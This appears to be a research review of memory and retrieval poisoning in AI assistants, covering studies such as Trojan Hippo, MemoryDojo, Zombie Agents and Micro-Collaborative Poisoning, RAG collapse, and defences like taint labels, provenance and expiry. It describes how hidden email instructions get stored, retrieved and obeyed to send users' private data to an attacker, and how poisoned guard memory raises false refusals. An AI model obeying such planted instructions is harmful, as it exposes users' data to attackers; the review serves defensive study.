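Suppose Ben asks his assistant to read his new mail, and one message hides an instruction about tax. The assistant's memory system stores the instruction along with the rest of the session. Weeks later, Ben asks for help with his tax return and mentions his income. The memory system retrieves the instruction, and the model follows it by using the assistant's email tool to send Ben's message to the attacker.

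Das and colleagues assume that the user and the developer are honest. The attacker controls only the sender name, subject and body of an incoming email, and cannot read the memory or write to it directly. Many earlier studies of memory poisoning gave the attacker direct access to the memory or treated the user as the attacker, which Das and colleagues consider less realistic. They do assume that the attacker knows the assistant's standing instructions, its tools and its type of memory. A real attacker could learn much of this by building a similar assistant, but would not know whether the attack had worked until stolen data arrived.

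Security researchers had already shown this kind of theft against ChatGPT and Gemini. According to Das and colleagues, those were mostly one-off demonstrations of flaws that companies soon patched, so they did not show how reliably the attack works across different designs.

### Success after 100 harmless sessions

The researchers compared four kinds of memory. A sliding window keeps the conversation history in the prompt and drops the oldest text when the prompt is full. RAG memory cuts past conversations into chunks of 512 characters and retrieves the eight closest to the user's message. Mem0, an open-source memory system, uses a language model to extract short facts from each exchange, reconciles them with older facts, and retrieves ten facts. An explicit list holds items the assistant has chosen to save, and every prompt includes the whole list.

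The private topics were finance, health, law, tax and identity. For each topic and type of memory, the researchers tuned an attack on one practice case and tested it on four new ones, three times each. Each success rate is therefore based on 60 trials across the five topics. The table shows how often the attack succeeded when 100 harmless sessions separated the planted email from the private conversation.

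| Memory | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, with attacks tuned for GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 100% | 60% | 35% |
| RAG | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| Mem0 | 80% | 85% | 0% |
| Explicit list | 85% | 15% | 5% |
| No memory | 5% | 0% | 0% |

For Gemini, the success rate did not decline steadily between the first session after the email and the hundredth. The individual rates are less certain than this overall result. When the researchers shuffled the harmless sessions 20 times, the standard deviation was 43 percentage points for RAG and 33 for the sliding window. The sliding window reached 100 per cent in 14 of the 20 orders and did much worse in the others. The low GPT-5 figures for Mem0 and the explicit list are weak evidence of safety, since nobody tuned the attack for that model.

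### Persistence and replication

*Trojan Hippo* demonstrates persistence, meaning that one stored instruction stays in memory, where repeated searches can retrieve it. Each trial planted one email and checked for one theft. The researchers did not count copies, so they did not measure replication, in which a retrieval leads the system to store another copy that later searches can also find. The attack does not need copies, because a single surviving entry can expose every later conversation on its topic.

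*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured the two effects separately in five memory systems. In the main test, an agent built on GPT-5.6-Luna worked through 93 sequences of 3 to 35 office, travel, banking or messaging tasks. The researchers added a malicious instruction to one tool result in the first task and let the agent continue. They identified the original poisoned entries by comparing the memory before and after that task. Any poisoned entry that a later task created or rewrote counted as a descendant.

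The table shows how often descendants were present when a later task retrieved poisoned text, and how often the agent carried out the attacker's aim in later tasks. The "tuned" columns cover instructions that an automated search adapted to each memory system.

| Memory system | Retrievals that included a descendant: plain | Tuned | Later tasks that carried out the aim: plain | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
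| A-MEM | 40% | 63% | 21% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 18% | 37% | 8% | 9% |
| Letta | 23% | 54% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 22% | 46% | 8% | 21% |
| Memora | 38% | 52% | 20% | 30% |

All five systems therefore produced descendants. But with plain instructions, the original entry was missing from only 1 to 8 per cent of these retrievals, so its persistence accounted for most of the exposure. The researchers suggest that several matching memories may make an instruction look like an established rule. The figures fit this but do not prove it, because tuning changed the wording as well as the number of descendants. A language model decided which entries were poisoned, and it counted fragments that might be unable to spread further.

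Existing memories gave some protection. When the researchers first loaded about 50 ordinary conversations and then ran tasks from mixed domains, no system carried out the attacker's aim in more than 5.3 per cent of later tasks, and Letta never did. With Memora, however, the attack still succeeded at least once in 45 per cent of runs.

### An instruction that renews itself

*Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack designed to reinforce itself. The agents tested were built on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, and could browse the web and run commands. The planted text told the agent to return to the attacker's web page during later tasks, so that each visit could put a fresh copy into memory. Ordinary injected instructions disappeared from a sliding window once newer text had filled it, but the self-renewing text was still present in every round of a test that ran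 for more than 20 rounds.

The researchers tested RAG memory using a 3,000-entry store and 300 tasks designed to lead the agent to the malicious page. The self-renewing attack left about 240 copies, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. In the 20 unrelated tasks that followed, about 23 of the top 50 results were malicious.

These numbers do not measure a rate of reproduction, because the 300 tasks kept exposing the agent to the page, which is how the ordinary injections reached 100 copies. The researchers also worded their text to match many kinds of query, so more than one change contributed to the extra 140 copies. Renewal also depends on the web page, so blocking the page would stop it, but the stored copies would remain.

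The attack's success rate depended heavily on what the agent stored. It succeeded in about 77 per cent of rounds when the agent kept its raw history, about 12 per cent when it wrote reflections on its work, and between 3 and 15 per cent when it distilled its experience into lessons. Summarising removed most of the malicious text, but sometimes turned some of it into a standing rule.

An agent can also strengthen a poisoned memory without copying it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes agents that save procedures as reusable skills. If a poisoned skill runs without an error, the agent treats its steps as validated and builds the next revision on them.

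### Why copies accumulate slowly in one store

A simple model shows how fast replication can fill one memory. Suppose each stored copy has a 0.1 chance of retrieval per cycle, independently of the others. A cycle that retrieves at least one copy writes one more with probability 0.5. With $n$ copies in the store, the expected number of additions in the next cycle is

$$A(n) = 0.5\,(1 - 0.9^n)$$

This gives 0.05 with one copy, 0.20 with five and 0.33 with ten. It never exceeds 0.5, because a cycle writes at most one copy however many it retrieves.

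Growth speeds up at first, then approaches a constant rate of one new copy every two cycles. On average, the second copy appears after 20 cycles and the tenth after about 63. The next 90 copies take about another 189 cycles.

A store that gains at most one copy per cycle gains at most $t$ copies in $t$ cycles, so its growth is at most linear. Growth is exponential only if the number of copies added per cycle rises in proportion to the number already present. That could happen briefly if each retrieved copy caused the agent to store another. But a top-k search returns at most $k$ copies, so the gain per search would soon level off at $k$ and growth would be linear again.

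When instructions spread among many applications, as with Morris II, the number of infected applications has no such ceiling while uninfected ones remain, because each infected application runs its own cycles. If each one infects another with probability 0.05 per cycle, the expected number of infected applications grows by 5 per cent per cycle, from one to about 17,000 after 200 cycles. By then, a single store that follows the model above would hold fewer than 101 copies on average.

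The model's estimate of the benefit of extra copies is probably too high. Identical texts have identical embeddings, so they rise and fall in the ranking together. Ten exact copies would have about the same chance of appearing as a single copy would, and the expected addition would stay near 0.05. More copies help the attacker mainly when their surrounding text differs, as it does in summaries of different sessions.

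### Why deleting the original leaves its descendants

Each copy is a separate entry with its own embedding, so a search can find it even after the original is deleted. If the model store holds ten copies and an operator deletes the first, the chance of retrieving at least one copy in the next cycle falls only from 0.65 to 0.61.

The problem also affects ordinary personal data. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) gives the example of Alice, who tells an agent her new door code on Monday. That evening, the agent saves a summary of the day and a separate fact about the code. On Tuesday, it uses the summary to write a weekly profile. Deleting Alice's message leaves three entries derived from it.

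A complete deletion must cover what the paper calls the lineage closure. For a set of entries $\Phi$, this is

$$Cl(\Phi) = \Phi \cup \{o : Anc(o) \cap \Phi \neq \emptyset\}$$

where $Anc(o)$ is the set of ancestors of entry $o$. The closure contains the chosen entries and everything derived from them, directly or through other entries. An operator can find it only if the system recorded each entry's parents when it wrote the entry.

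### Approval and limits on writing

A system can ask the user to approve each new memory. *PerMIT* (2026) moves towards this by replacing the memory in the Trojan Hippo benchmark with one that has a confirmation interface. Approval suits an explicit list of short items, since users can recognise a false statement about their own preferences. It is impractical for RAG memory, which stores every conversation in chunks. Users may also tire and stop reading, as they may when reviewing email drafts.

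User approval slows the copying of malicious instructions more reliably than it keeps them out of memory. If the user rejects nine in ten malicious copies, the maximum in the model falls from 0.5 to 0.05 additions per cycle, but a single mistaken approval still gives the attacker a lasting entry in memory.

Das and colleagues tested automatic rules instead. The table gives the attack's success rates against Gemini 3.1 Pro after 100 harmless sessions. The last column gives the agent's average success rate on seven kinds of legitimate task, with RAG memory and no attack.

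| Rule | Explicit list | Mem0 | RAG | Sliding window | Legitimate tasks, RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 80% | 85% | 100% | 99% |
| Store only the user's messages | Not applicable | 10% | 5% | 5% | 89% |
| Store nothing from sessions that read untrusted content | 0% | 5% | 5% | 0% | 71% |
| Limit entries to 80 characters | 85% | 20% | 30% | Not applicable | 89% |
| Label untrusted text and block sending | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 71% |

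Storing only the user's messages worked well relative to the usefulness lost. The loss was mostly in the assistant's ability to recall its own earlier suggestions, where success with RAG fell from 95 to 25 per cent. The 5 per cent of attacks that still succeeded may have little to do with memory, because the same share succeeded against an assistant without memory. The length limit is the weakest rule, since an attacker can write a shorter instruction.

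### Separating trusted from untrusted text

The last rule in the table lets the assistant keep untrusted text but restricts what it can do afterwards. A session becomes tainted as soon as the assistant reads the inbox or retrieves a tainted memory, and it stays tainted until it ends. The assistant cannot send anything from a tainted session, and every memory it writes in one is also tainted.

Das and colleagues prove that this stops the attack. To send the stolen data, the later session would have to be untainted. But the assistant stored the instruction in a session that had read the inbox, so the instruction has a taint label, and retrieving it taints the later session. The same reasoning covers descendants, because a session must retrieve the instruction before copying it. The proof assumes that tainted content never reaches an entry without its label.

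The rule makes an email assistant much less useful. Reading a message and then replying to it requires manual intervention, and the success rate fell to zero on two of the seven kinds of task. The rule would have little effect on the usefulness of an assistant that never sends anything.

Keeping trusted and untrusted text in separate stores applies the same idea to storage and makes it easy to search only trusted entries before a sensitive action. The separation weakens if the system merges both sets of results into one prompt, or if the assistant summarises an untrusted page and saves the summary as its own note. To prevent the second problem, the system must put any summary that used untrusted text in the untrusted store. If an assistant reads mail in most sessions, little of what it saves would then go into the trusted store.

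A milder approach ranks untrusted entries lower. *Membrane* (2026) tested this on a memory of safety lessons that a guard model consults before it allows or refuses a request. An attacker who could write directly to the memory raised the rate of false refusals to 32.1 per cent. When the researchers reduced the weight of unvetted entries to 0.1, searches stopped returning the planted entries and the false refusal rate returned to normal. This approach is harder to apply to an email assistant, because users often want it to retrieve what other people have written.

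### Recording descent

Provenance records can track an entry's origin through later summaries. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) stores a list of parents with each entry and a weight for how strongly each parent influenced it. The system treats an entry as untrusted if it traces back to an external source and every link between them is strong enough. The assistant may still read the entry, but the system refuses sensitive actions that rely on it.

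Ouyang and Hou tested the design on three scripted attacks. In one, the attacker planted only the pieces of an instruction, and the agent assembled them into a note of its own. MemLineage stopped all three attacks, while signatures alone stopped one. In six banking tasks with a live model and a deliberately vulnerable set-up, every attack succeeded without the lineage check and none succeeded with it. With the ordinary set-up, only one in six succeeded even without a defence, so the results from the vulnerable set-up show that the mechanism works but don't measure how much risk it removes in practice.

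It is difficult to decide which memories influenced a new one. Ouyang and Hou modelled a judge that gives the first link a weight of 0.9 and multiplies the weight by 0.7 at each further step. The fifth link's weight is then $0.9 \times 0.7^4 \approx 0.22$. A threshold of 0.3 catches the first link but misses the fifth, so the text is no longer marked as untrusted. They found that a system that allows five steps needs a threshold of 0.1 or lower. Lowering the threshold also marks more harmless notes as untrusted.

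*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) proposes having a trusted monitor record each item's true origin, so that the agent cannot raise an item's authority by rewriting it. This avoids having to judge whether an item looks malicious, which is hard once the agent has paraphrased an attacker's text.

The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that most work on provenance consists of static logs, which lack the records of which text was derived from which that deletion and rollback require. Deleting an entire lineage also assumes that the record is complete and has no loops, but agents that delegate work to one another can create harmless loops. Deleting a lineage can also destroy useful text. In Alice's case, the system would have to rebuild the weekly profile from the remaining messages.

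### Expiry

Expiry removes descendants even when there is no record of where they came from. In the model, a lone copy produces 0.05 new copies per cycle. If every entry expires after 10 cycles, each copy leaves at most 0.5 successors on average, and the text dies out. Extinction is certain only for lifetimes of up to 20 cycles. With a lifetime of 60 cycles, the text could settle at about 28 copies, with new ones replacing those that expire.

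A lifetime short enough to stop replication may therefore be too short for memories users value, such as a long-standing dietary restriction. In the *Zombie Agents* experiment, a sliding window, which is a form of expiry, removed ordinary injections but not the text that kept renewing itself.

Deleting entries that haven't been used recently could remove an instruction that is only retrieved for a rare topic, such as the trigger-dependent memories in *MemPoison* (2026), but it would leave a copy that searches retrieve often.

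### Signed memory entries

A signature lets a system check who wrote an entry and whether anyone has changed it since. *SMSR* (2026) describes a version in which a trusted server attaches a tag to each legitimate write:

$$\tau_i = \text{HMAC}_K(\text{content}_i \,\|\, \text{session}_i \,\|\, \text{time}_i)$$

HMAC is a standard function that computes a short code, called a tag, from a text and a secret key $K$. At retrieval, the system discards any entry whose tag does not match its text. An attacker who breaks into the database but lacks the key cannot add an entry that passes the check.

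The tag proves who wrote an entry but doesn't show that the entry is harmless. Trojan Hippo's attacker never accesses the database directly. The assistant reads the email and writes the memory through its normal process, so the server would sign the malicious instruction like any other entry. It would sign the instruction's descendants too. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) describes a similar failure in which an attacker takes over a plugin that is allowed to write to memory, and the plugin's forged entries pass the check.

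SMSR adds a second step for entries that pass. It draws several random samples from the retrieved candidates, has the model answer from each sample, and keeps an answer that agrees with the majority. This helps when malicious entries are rare, but replication makes it less effective because each additional copy among the candidates makes a malicious majority more likely.

Signatures are more useful when they also cover the record of where an entry came from. MemLineage's signature covers each entry's list of parents and their weights, so an attacker cannot hide the entry's external origin by editing the list.

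## RAG collapse: systems that retrieve their own writing

A RAG system can fill up with repeated text even without an attacker. If the system stores its answers, or people publish them where it later searches, it begins to retrieve its own writing as evidence. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) ran 1,528 simulations of this process with 1,019 questions and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 1,216 simulations (79.6 per cent), the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time, an outcome they call RAG collapse. They call an article self-authored if the model generated it from its own answer to the same question.

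### From answer to source and back

One of the questions was "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" (Twitch is a live video site). GPT-5.2 answered it ten times from six web pages. All ten answers named Kai Cenat, five named xQc and two named Squeezie. The researchers then ran this loop:

1. They picked one answer at random, removed its citations and had the model expand it into an online article without changing the answer.
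2. They replaced one of the original pages with the article.
3. The model answered the question ten more times from the new set of pages.
4. They turned one of the new answers into the next article, and so on.

By the fifth round, every streamer appeared in either all ten answers or none. Ninja, a frequent choice at first, had disappeared, and xQc was now in every answer.

This version, Replace One, puts each article straight into the prompt. A harsher version, Replace All, replaces every page in every round. In the most realistic version, Search, each new article joins a pool with the original pages, and the system retrieves the ten chunks most relevant to the question. Chunks the system had written appeared in these results more often than their share of the pool would predict. Druck and Smith suggest that these chunks may be closer in meaning to the question, but did not test this. Their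 explanation is plausible because the stored articles were written to answer the question.

### How often the answers collapsed

Druck and Smith use two definitions of collapse. For entity questions, which compare named things such as streamers or restaurants, a round has collapsed if all ten answers name the same things. For "editorial" questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding, a round has collapsed if GPT-5.2 judges every sampled pair of answers to be paraphrases of each other.

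The sample contains 10 of the 45 possible pairs. If nine answers agreed and one differed, the sample would miss the differing answer about 8 per cent of the time. The entity test ignores differences in wording and order, so a "collapsed" round can still contain answers that read differently.

| Simulation and model | Entity questions, start | End | Editorial questions, start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
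| Replace All, GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% | 88% | 30% | 91% |
| Replace One, GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% | 88% | 21% | 95% |
| Replace One, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% | 92% | 11% | 98% |
| Replace One, Gemini 3 Pro | 3% | 80% | 7% | 69% |
| Search, GPT-5.2 Chat | 2% | 77% | 32% | 75% |
| Search, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 74% | 8% | 83% |

The "start" columns show rounds that met the definition of collapse before any self-authored text arrived. These are about 8 per cent of all simulations, so the headline figure slightly overstates the loop's effect. The loop still explains most of the collapses, because answers did not collapse in a control without self-authored articles. About two thirds of the simulations used Search, and 75 per cent of those collapsed, compared with 88 per cent of those that forced the articles into the prompt.

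When one self-authored article replaced one of five to ten pages, 22.8 per cent of entity questions collapsed. Replacing every page raised this only to 28.7 per cent.

The simulations don't include the new human-written pages that would normally keep appearing, which probably makes collapse more likely. They also don't show that collapse is already happening on the web. GPTZero, an AI-text detector, classified 42.7 per cent of the pages ChatGPT cited for these questions in June 2026 as wholly or partly AI-generated, but it cannot identify which model wrote them.

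### Why a single article has so much influence

In the second round of Replace One, self-authored articles had a citation rate of 38.9 per cent. The rate was 9.4 per cent for original pages that GPTZero classified as AI-generated and 7.4 per cent for human-written ones, so being AI-generated made little difference by itself.

The self-authored articles also answered the question more directly, which could explain the gap. But when Druck and Smith compared only pages with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, self-authored articles still had the higher rate, at 38.2 per cent against 13.3 per cent for originals. They suspect that the model favours its own work, but cannot tell whether it responds to the style or to an answer that matches its own reasoning.

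*LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 showed no overall preference for their own writing when they answered factual questions from pairs of passages. The model-written passages paraphrased human ones and kept the same facts, whereas in *RAG Collapse* the model chose which facts its articles contained. The two results are compatible if the selection of facts matters more than the style, though the studies also used models two years apart and different kinds of questions.

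Search systems do not always favour generated text. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) reports that the embedding model Contriever strongly favoured human-written passages after training on a human-written collection, and model-written passages after training on a generated version of the same collection. Training a retriever on the system's own output could therefore strengthen the loop.

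### The difference from training on model output

Model collapse is an older problem that arises when developers repeatedly train a model on text it generated. Druck and Smith illustrate it with a fair die. Ten rolls contain no 2 about 16 per cent of the time. If someone reweights the die to match ten rolls without a 2, it can never roll a 2 again. A model trained on its own output loses rare words and opinions in a similar way, and the loss is in its weights.

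RAG collapse changes only the retrieved documents, not the model's weights, so an operator can in principle undo it by deleting the generated documents. Undoing model collapse requires retraining or going back to an earlier model. But RAG collapse can happen much faster. A training set contains a large part of the internet, whereas these prompts held about ten passages, so one new article could change the answer on the next search.

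### Stable accuracy can hide the problem

Collapse is easy to miss if an operator measures only how many answers are correct. In *Spiral of Silence*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) added the answers of five language models to a search index over ten rounds, using 200 questions from each of four standard sets. Human-written text fell to less than 10 per cent of the top 50 results, but the share of correct answers stayed about the same.

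Eventually, fewer than 1 per cent of answers changed between right and wrong from one round to the next. The retrieved texts almost always contained the correct answer when the model was right, and almost never did when it was wrong. Correct human-written documents were still in the index, but the model's repeated mistakes had pushed them down the ranking.

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) found the same stable accuracy in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, using articles that a small model had written from web search results. When these articles made up 67 per cent of the pool, they filled about 80 per cent of the top ten places, and accuracy stayed close to its original 68 per cent. The articles did not come from the system's own answers, so the experiment shows that generated text can displace its sources by ranking higher, even without a loop.

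### A system that boosts its own summaries

Some designs deliberately rank generated text higher. freeCodeCamp's tutorial *How to Build a Self Learning RAG System with Knowledge Reflection* describes one. When someone adds a document, the system looks for source documents with a similarity above 0.65 and passes at most three of them to a language model. The model writes three sentences on what the new document adds, how it connects to the others and what remains unanswered. The system stores this "reflection" and multiplies its score by 1.5 in later searches. It also combines groups of reflections into summaries and multiplies their scores by 1.8.

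Suppose a reflection scores 0.60 for a question and a source document scores 0.80. The boost changes their order:

$$0.60 \times 1.5 = 0.90 > 0.80$$

Any reflection that scores more than two thirds as much as a source will pass it.

The effect can be stronger in the tutorial's design, which applies the boost to a combined ranking rather than directly to cosine similarity. Reciprocal rank fusion, the method that combines the rankings, usually gives a passage $1/(60+r)$ points for rank $r$ in each search and adds up the points. Suppose two searches each return 20 passages. A source that comes first in both scores $2/61 \approx 0.033$, while a reflection that comes last in both scores $1.5 \times 2/80 \approx 0.038$ after the boost. With these numbers, a source could beat a reflection only if one of the searches missed the reflection, even though, according to the tutorial, source documents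 should rank higher on specific factual questions.

This design does not form a complete loop, because it writes reflections when documents arrive, bases them only on documents labelled as sources, and does not store its answers to users. The loop closes if someone saves an answer and adds it as a new document, because the system labels every added document as a source. Even without a loop, a false claim in one document can enter a reflection and gain the boost.

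### Repeated content and obeyed commands

The *RAG Collapse* simulations show that feedback can occur without an attacker. The researchers planted no instructions and measured only what the answers had in common, so the results do not show that a planted instruction would spread in the same way. A model that repeats a streamer's name is using a document as evidence. Following an instruction in a document to send an email is a different behaviour, and its success rate would have to be measured separately.

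The loop also seems more likely to preserve claims than commands. Each round kept the substance of an answer but changed the wording. An instruction to forward someone's mail is not part of an answer about streamers, so the model would probably leave it out unless the instruction also made the model copy it, as the text in Morris II did.

A false claim could survive more easily, but the attacker would not control the outcome. When Druck and Smith repeated the Twitch simulation nine times, different streamers survived each time. Names that appeared in few of the first ten answers usually vanished, while names that appeared in all ten dropped out only 7 to 10 per cent of the time. If planted claims behave similarly, the loop would tend to remove those that rarely reach an answer and keep those that already dominate.

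Obvious falsehoods may be easier to screen out. Yu and colleagues also tested clickbait articles with altered facts. When these made up 67 per cent of the pool, they took 19 per cent of the top ten places under BM25 and less than 0.1 per cent when a language model ranked the results. The answering model cited almost none of them. The same language-model ranker gave most of the top places to the better-written synthetic articles, so a ranker that screens out falsehoods can still fill most of the top results with generated text.

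### Labels and lower rankings

Druck and Smith suggest filtering out AI-generated pages, removing near-duplicates from search results, and prompting or training the model to favour diversity. They tested none of these. Filtering the open web depends on detectors that miss some generated text, and one AI-generated article was often enough to start a collapse.

A private knowledge base has an advantage here because the system can label its own writing when it stores it. The freeCodeCamp design does this and lets users restrict a search to source documents. This restriction keeps labelled reflections out of the prompt, but it also removes their benefit for broad questions that no single document answers.

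Lowering the rank of generated text is a compromise. With a multiplier of 0.5 instead of 1.5, a reflection that scores 0.90 falls to 0.45, below a source at 0.80. *Membrane*'s test of a 0.1 weight on unvetted memories suggests that down-ranking can work against planted entries, but it did not involve a loop of self-authored answers. If there are too few sources to fill the top-k, the generated text still enters the prompt, and the model may rely on it heavily.

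### Checks before storage

In *Bidirectional RAG*, Chinthala (2025) tested a system that stores an answer only if it passes three checks. The retrieved documents must support the answer's sentences, the answer must cite only documents that the system retrieved, and it must not closely duplicate an existing entry. The table gives averages over four sets of questions.

| | No write-back | Store every answer | Store after checks |
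|---|---|---|---|
| Documents added | 0 | 500 | 140 |
| Questions with a close match in the store | 20% | 71% | 41% |
| Citation accuracy (F1) | 58% | 17% | 33% |
| Time per question | 32 s | 54 s | 71 s |

The checks roughly doubled citation accuracy compared with storing everything, but accuracy remained far below the level without write-back. The improvement in matches is less meaningful, because any sufficiently similar text counts as a match, including the system's own answers, even incorrect ones. The test used a small model and 500 questions per set, and Chinthala did not study longer-term drift.

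The support check compares a new answer with whatever the system retrieved, which can include earlier generated answers. A mistake that passes the check once can then count as support for later answers that repeat it. An answer that repeats a planted falsehood can also pass, because the planted document supports it. Checking only against original sources would prevent the first problem but not the second, and it requires the provenance records discussed with Trojan Hippo.

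Checking only for relevance or novelty helps even less. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) gives the example of an agent that records Alice's graduation year as 2015 when it was 2012 in the conversation. The wrong year is as relevant and new as the right one, so only comparing the record with the conversation can reveal the error.

Write-back can still be useful if the system limits what it stores. *Training the Knowledge Base through Evidence Distillation and Write-Back Enrichment* reports improvements in all 48 settings tested. Its system selected questions for which retrieval had led to a correct answer, and condensed the documents that had helped. It therefore reorganised existing evidence rather than storing the model's answers as new evidence. This selection requires known correct answers, which an operator rarely has for the questions users ask.

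## Micro-Collaborative Poisoning: one false claim spread over five documents

In Micro-Collaborative Poisoning, an attacker plants several passages that each weakly support the same false answer. The attacker creates this repetition deliberately, whereas in RAG collapse it builds up without an attacker as a system retrieves its own writing. In *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026) planted five such passages per question and measured which features of a RAG system made the attack more likely to succeed.

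Suppose a museum opened in 1928 and an attacker wants the system to answer 1931. A direct attack plants a passage that repeats the question and states the wrong year. The collaborative version plants five short, neutral passages, each containing mostly harmless background and some support for 1931. None mentions 1928, and some favour 1931 more openly than others. The attacker hopes that several will reach the prompt together and that the model will treat their agreement as confirmation.

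### The experiment

The researchers used 100 pairs of similar questions, with one question in each pair from HotpotQA and the other from MS MARCO. HotpotQA questions often require facts from several documents, while MS MARCO questions usually need a single web passage. The researchers then tested every combination of these settings:

| Setting | Options |
|---|---|
| Question set | HotpotQA; MS MARCO |
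| Retriever | BM25; dense retrieval with the embedding model BGE; graph retrieval, which follows links between related documents |
| Passages retrieved ($k$) | 2; 3; 5 |
| Databases | One, poisoned; two, one of them poisoned; two, both poisoned |
| Answering model | Llama 4 Scout; gpt-oss-120b |

This gives $2 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 2 = 108$ configurations. To separate the effects of the settings, Pereira and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the results. The five largest effects on the attack success rate (ASR) were

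$$\text{ASR} \approx b_0 + 0.110\,P + 0.088\,M + 0.076\,K - 0.084\,D - 0.064\,G + \dots$$

Each letter equals 1 if its setting applies and 0 otherwise. $P$ stands for poisoning the second database, $M$ for using gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout, $K$ for $k=5$ instead of $k=2$, $D$ for having a second database, and $G$ for graph retrieval instead of BM25. The coefficient of 0.076 for $K$ means that the ASR rose by an average of 7.6 percentage points when $k$ went from 2 to 5 and the other settings stayed the same.

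The coefficients are differences from a starting configuration, so they do not measure how often the attack worked. The paper gives no standard errors for them, so it is hard to tell whether the difference between 0.084 and 0.076 is due to chance.

Gpt-oss-120b gave the attacker's answer more often than Llama 4 Scout, the other answering model, partly because it declined to answer 6.4 percentage points less often.

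### The second database was a copy

Pereira and colleagues conclude that diverse clean databases protect a system, but the second database in their experiment held the same documents as the first. Adding the coefficients for each arrangement gives the effect of this copy.

| Arrangement | Change in ASR (points) | Change in correct answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One database, poisoned | Starting point | Starting point |
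| Two databases, one poisoned | −8.4 | +12.4 |
| Two databases, both poisoned | −8.4 + 11.0 = +2.6 | +12.4 − 11.6 = +0.8 |

The clean copy added no new facts, but it duplicated the unpoisoned passages, so they could fill more of the top-k, and the ASR fell. Poisoning the copy as well doubled the planted passages, which restored the original ratio of planted to unpoisoned text and returned the results almost to their starting level. The 11-point increase therefore measures the loss of the clean copy's protection. A system with two poisoned databases was only slightly more vulnerable than a system whose only database was poisoned.

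This pattern suggests that the balance between genuine and planted passages matters more than the number of databases. The experiment did not test an independent second source, such as an official register alongside a public wiki. Such a source might help more, because it could contain evidence the first one lacks and the attacker might be unable to write to it. An ordinary backup offers less protection than the clean copy did in this test, because it normally includes the planted documents.

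### Retrieving more passages

Going from $k=2$ to $k=5$ also raised Poison@k, the chance that at least one planted passage reached the prompt, by 14.1 points. Poison@k does not distinguish one planted passage from five, so it cannot show whether the attack succeeded more often because several arrived together.

The study retrieved at most five passages, the same number the attacker had planted. Zou and colleagues tested larger values of $k$ in *PoisonedRAG* and found that the ASR fell once $k$ exceeded the number of planted texts, because every additional passage retrieved was legitimate. If a system retrieves 20 passages, five planted ones can make up at most a quarter of the results. The increase between $k=2$ and $k=5$ is therefore a poor guide to systems that retrieve many more passages.

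Dense retrieval lost at least part of its advantage over BM25 at $k=5$ on MS MARCO. In a second regression, which included interactions between settings, the combination of dense retrieval, $k=5$ and MS MARCO added 14.2 points to the ASR beyond what the separate settings and their pairs predicted. With $k=3$ instead, it added 8.8 points. Pereira and colleagues say only that the advantage can shrink. The figures do not show that dense retrieval became worse than BM25, because its total effect also depends on the other terms that involve it. The paper lists the large effects in this regression twice, and one list omits four interactions that the other reports as large enough to qualify, but both include the 14.2 points.

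### Comparison with a direct attack

In an earlier experiment with the same question pairs, retrievers and answering models, the same group planted a passage that stated the false answer openly (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026, *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*). The table compares the changes in ASR.

| Change of setting | Direct attack (points) | Micro-Collaborative Poisoning (points) |
|---|---|---|
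| Graph retrieval in place of BM25 | −14.3 | −6.4 |
| Second database added | −4.4 | −8.4 |
| Second database poisoned | +6.2 | +11.0 |
| $k=5$ in place of $k=2$ | At most 4.4 either way | +7.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b in place of Llama 4 Scout | +16.9 | +8.8 |

Better retrievers thus protected less against the collaborative attack, while retrieval depth and the databases mattered more. The researchers attribute this to weak evidence accumulating across passages. But the direct attack used one planted passage per question and the collaborative attack used five, so the attacks differed in the number of passages as well as in how openly the passages stated the false claim. A larger $k$ might also have helped five openly false passages more than it helped one. A fairer comparison would give both attacks the same number of passages.

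The attack is new because each passage reveals less of the false claim. *PoisonedRAG* already planted five passages per question, so the number of passages is not new.

### How often the passages arrive together

Redundancy helps an attacker because the attack can still work when some passages are missing. Suppose each of five planted passages has a 0.3 chance of retrieval, independently of the others, and the top-k has room for all of them. The chance that exactly $j$ arrive is

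$$P(j) = \binom{5}{j}\,0.3^{\,j}\,0.7^{\,5-j}$$

where $\binom{5}{j}$ is the number of ways to choose $j$ passages from five. No passage arrives with probability $0.7^5 \approx 0.17$, so at least one arrives 83 per cent of the time. At least two arrive 47 per cent of the time. All five arrive with probability $0.3^5$, or only 0.24 per cent of the time.

Under these conditions, a payload that needs every piece would almost always fail. Even if it had only two pieces, both would be retrieved just 9 per cent of the time. With five interchangeable passages, at least two would be retrieved 47 per cent of the time.

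The value of partial delivery depends on how the model responds to it. If $f(j)$ is the chance of success when $j$ planted passages are in the prompt, the overall chance is

$$p = \sum_{j=0}^{5} P(j)\,f(j)$$

For Natural Questions, Zou and colleagues measured $f(j)$ by fixing the number of planted texts among the five in the prompt.

| Planted passages in the prompt | Chance under the independent model | ASR in *PoisonedRAG* |
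|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.0% | 48% |
| 2 | 30.9% | 76% |
| 3 | 13.2% | 84% |
| 4 | 2.8% | 90% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 100% |

Combining the two columns gives an overall success rate of about 55 per cent. If the attack worked only when all five documents were present, the rate could not exceed 0.24 per cent. The texts in *PoisonedRAG* stated the false answer openly, so 55 per cent is too high for Micro-Collaborative Poisoning if its weaker passages persuade the model less often.

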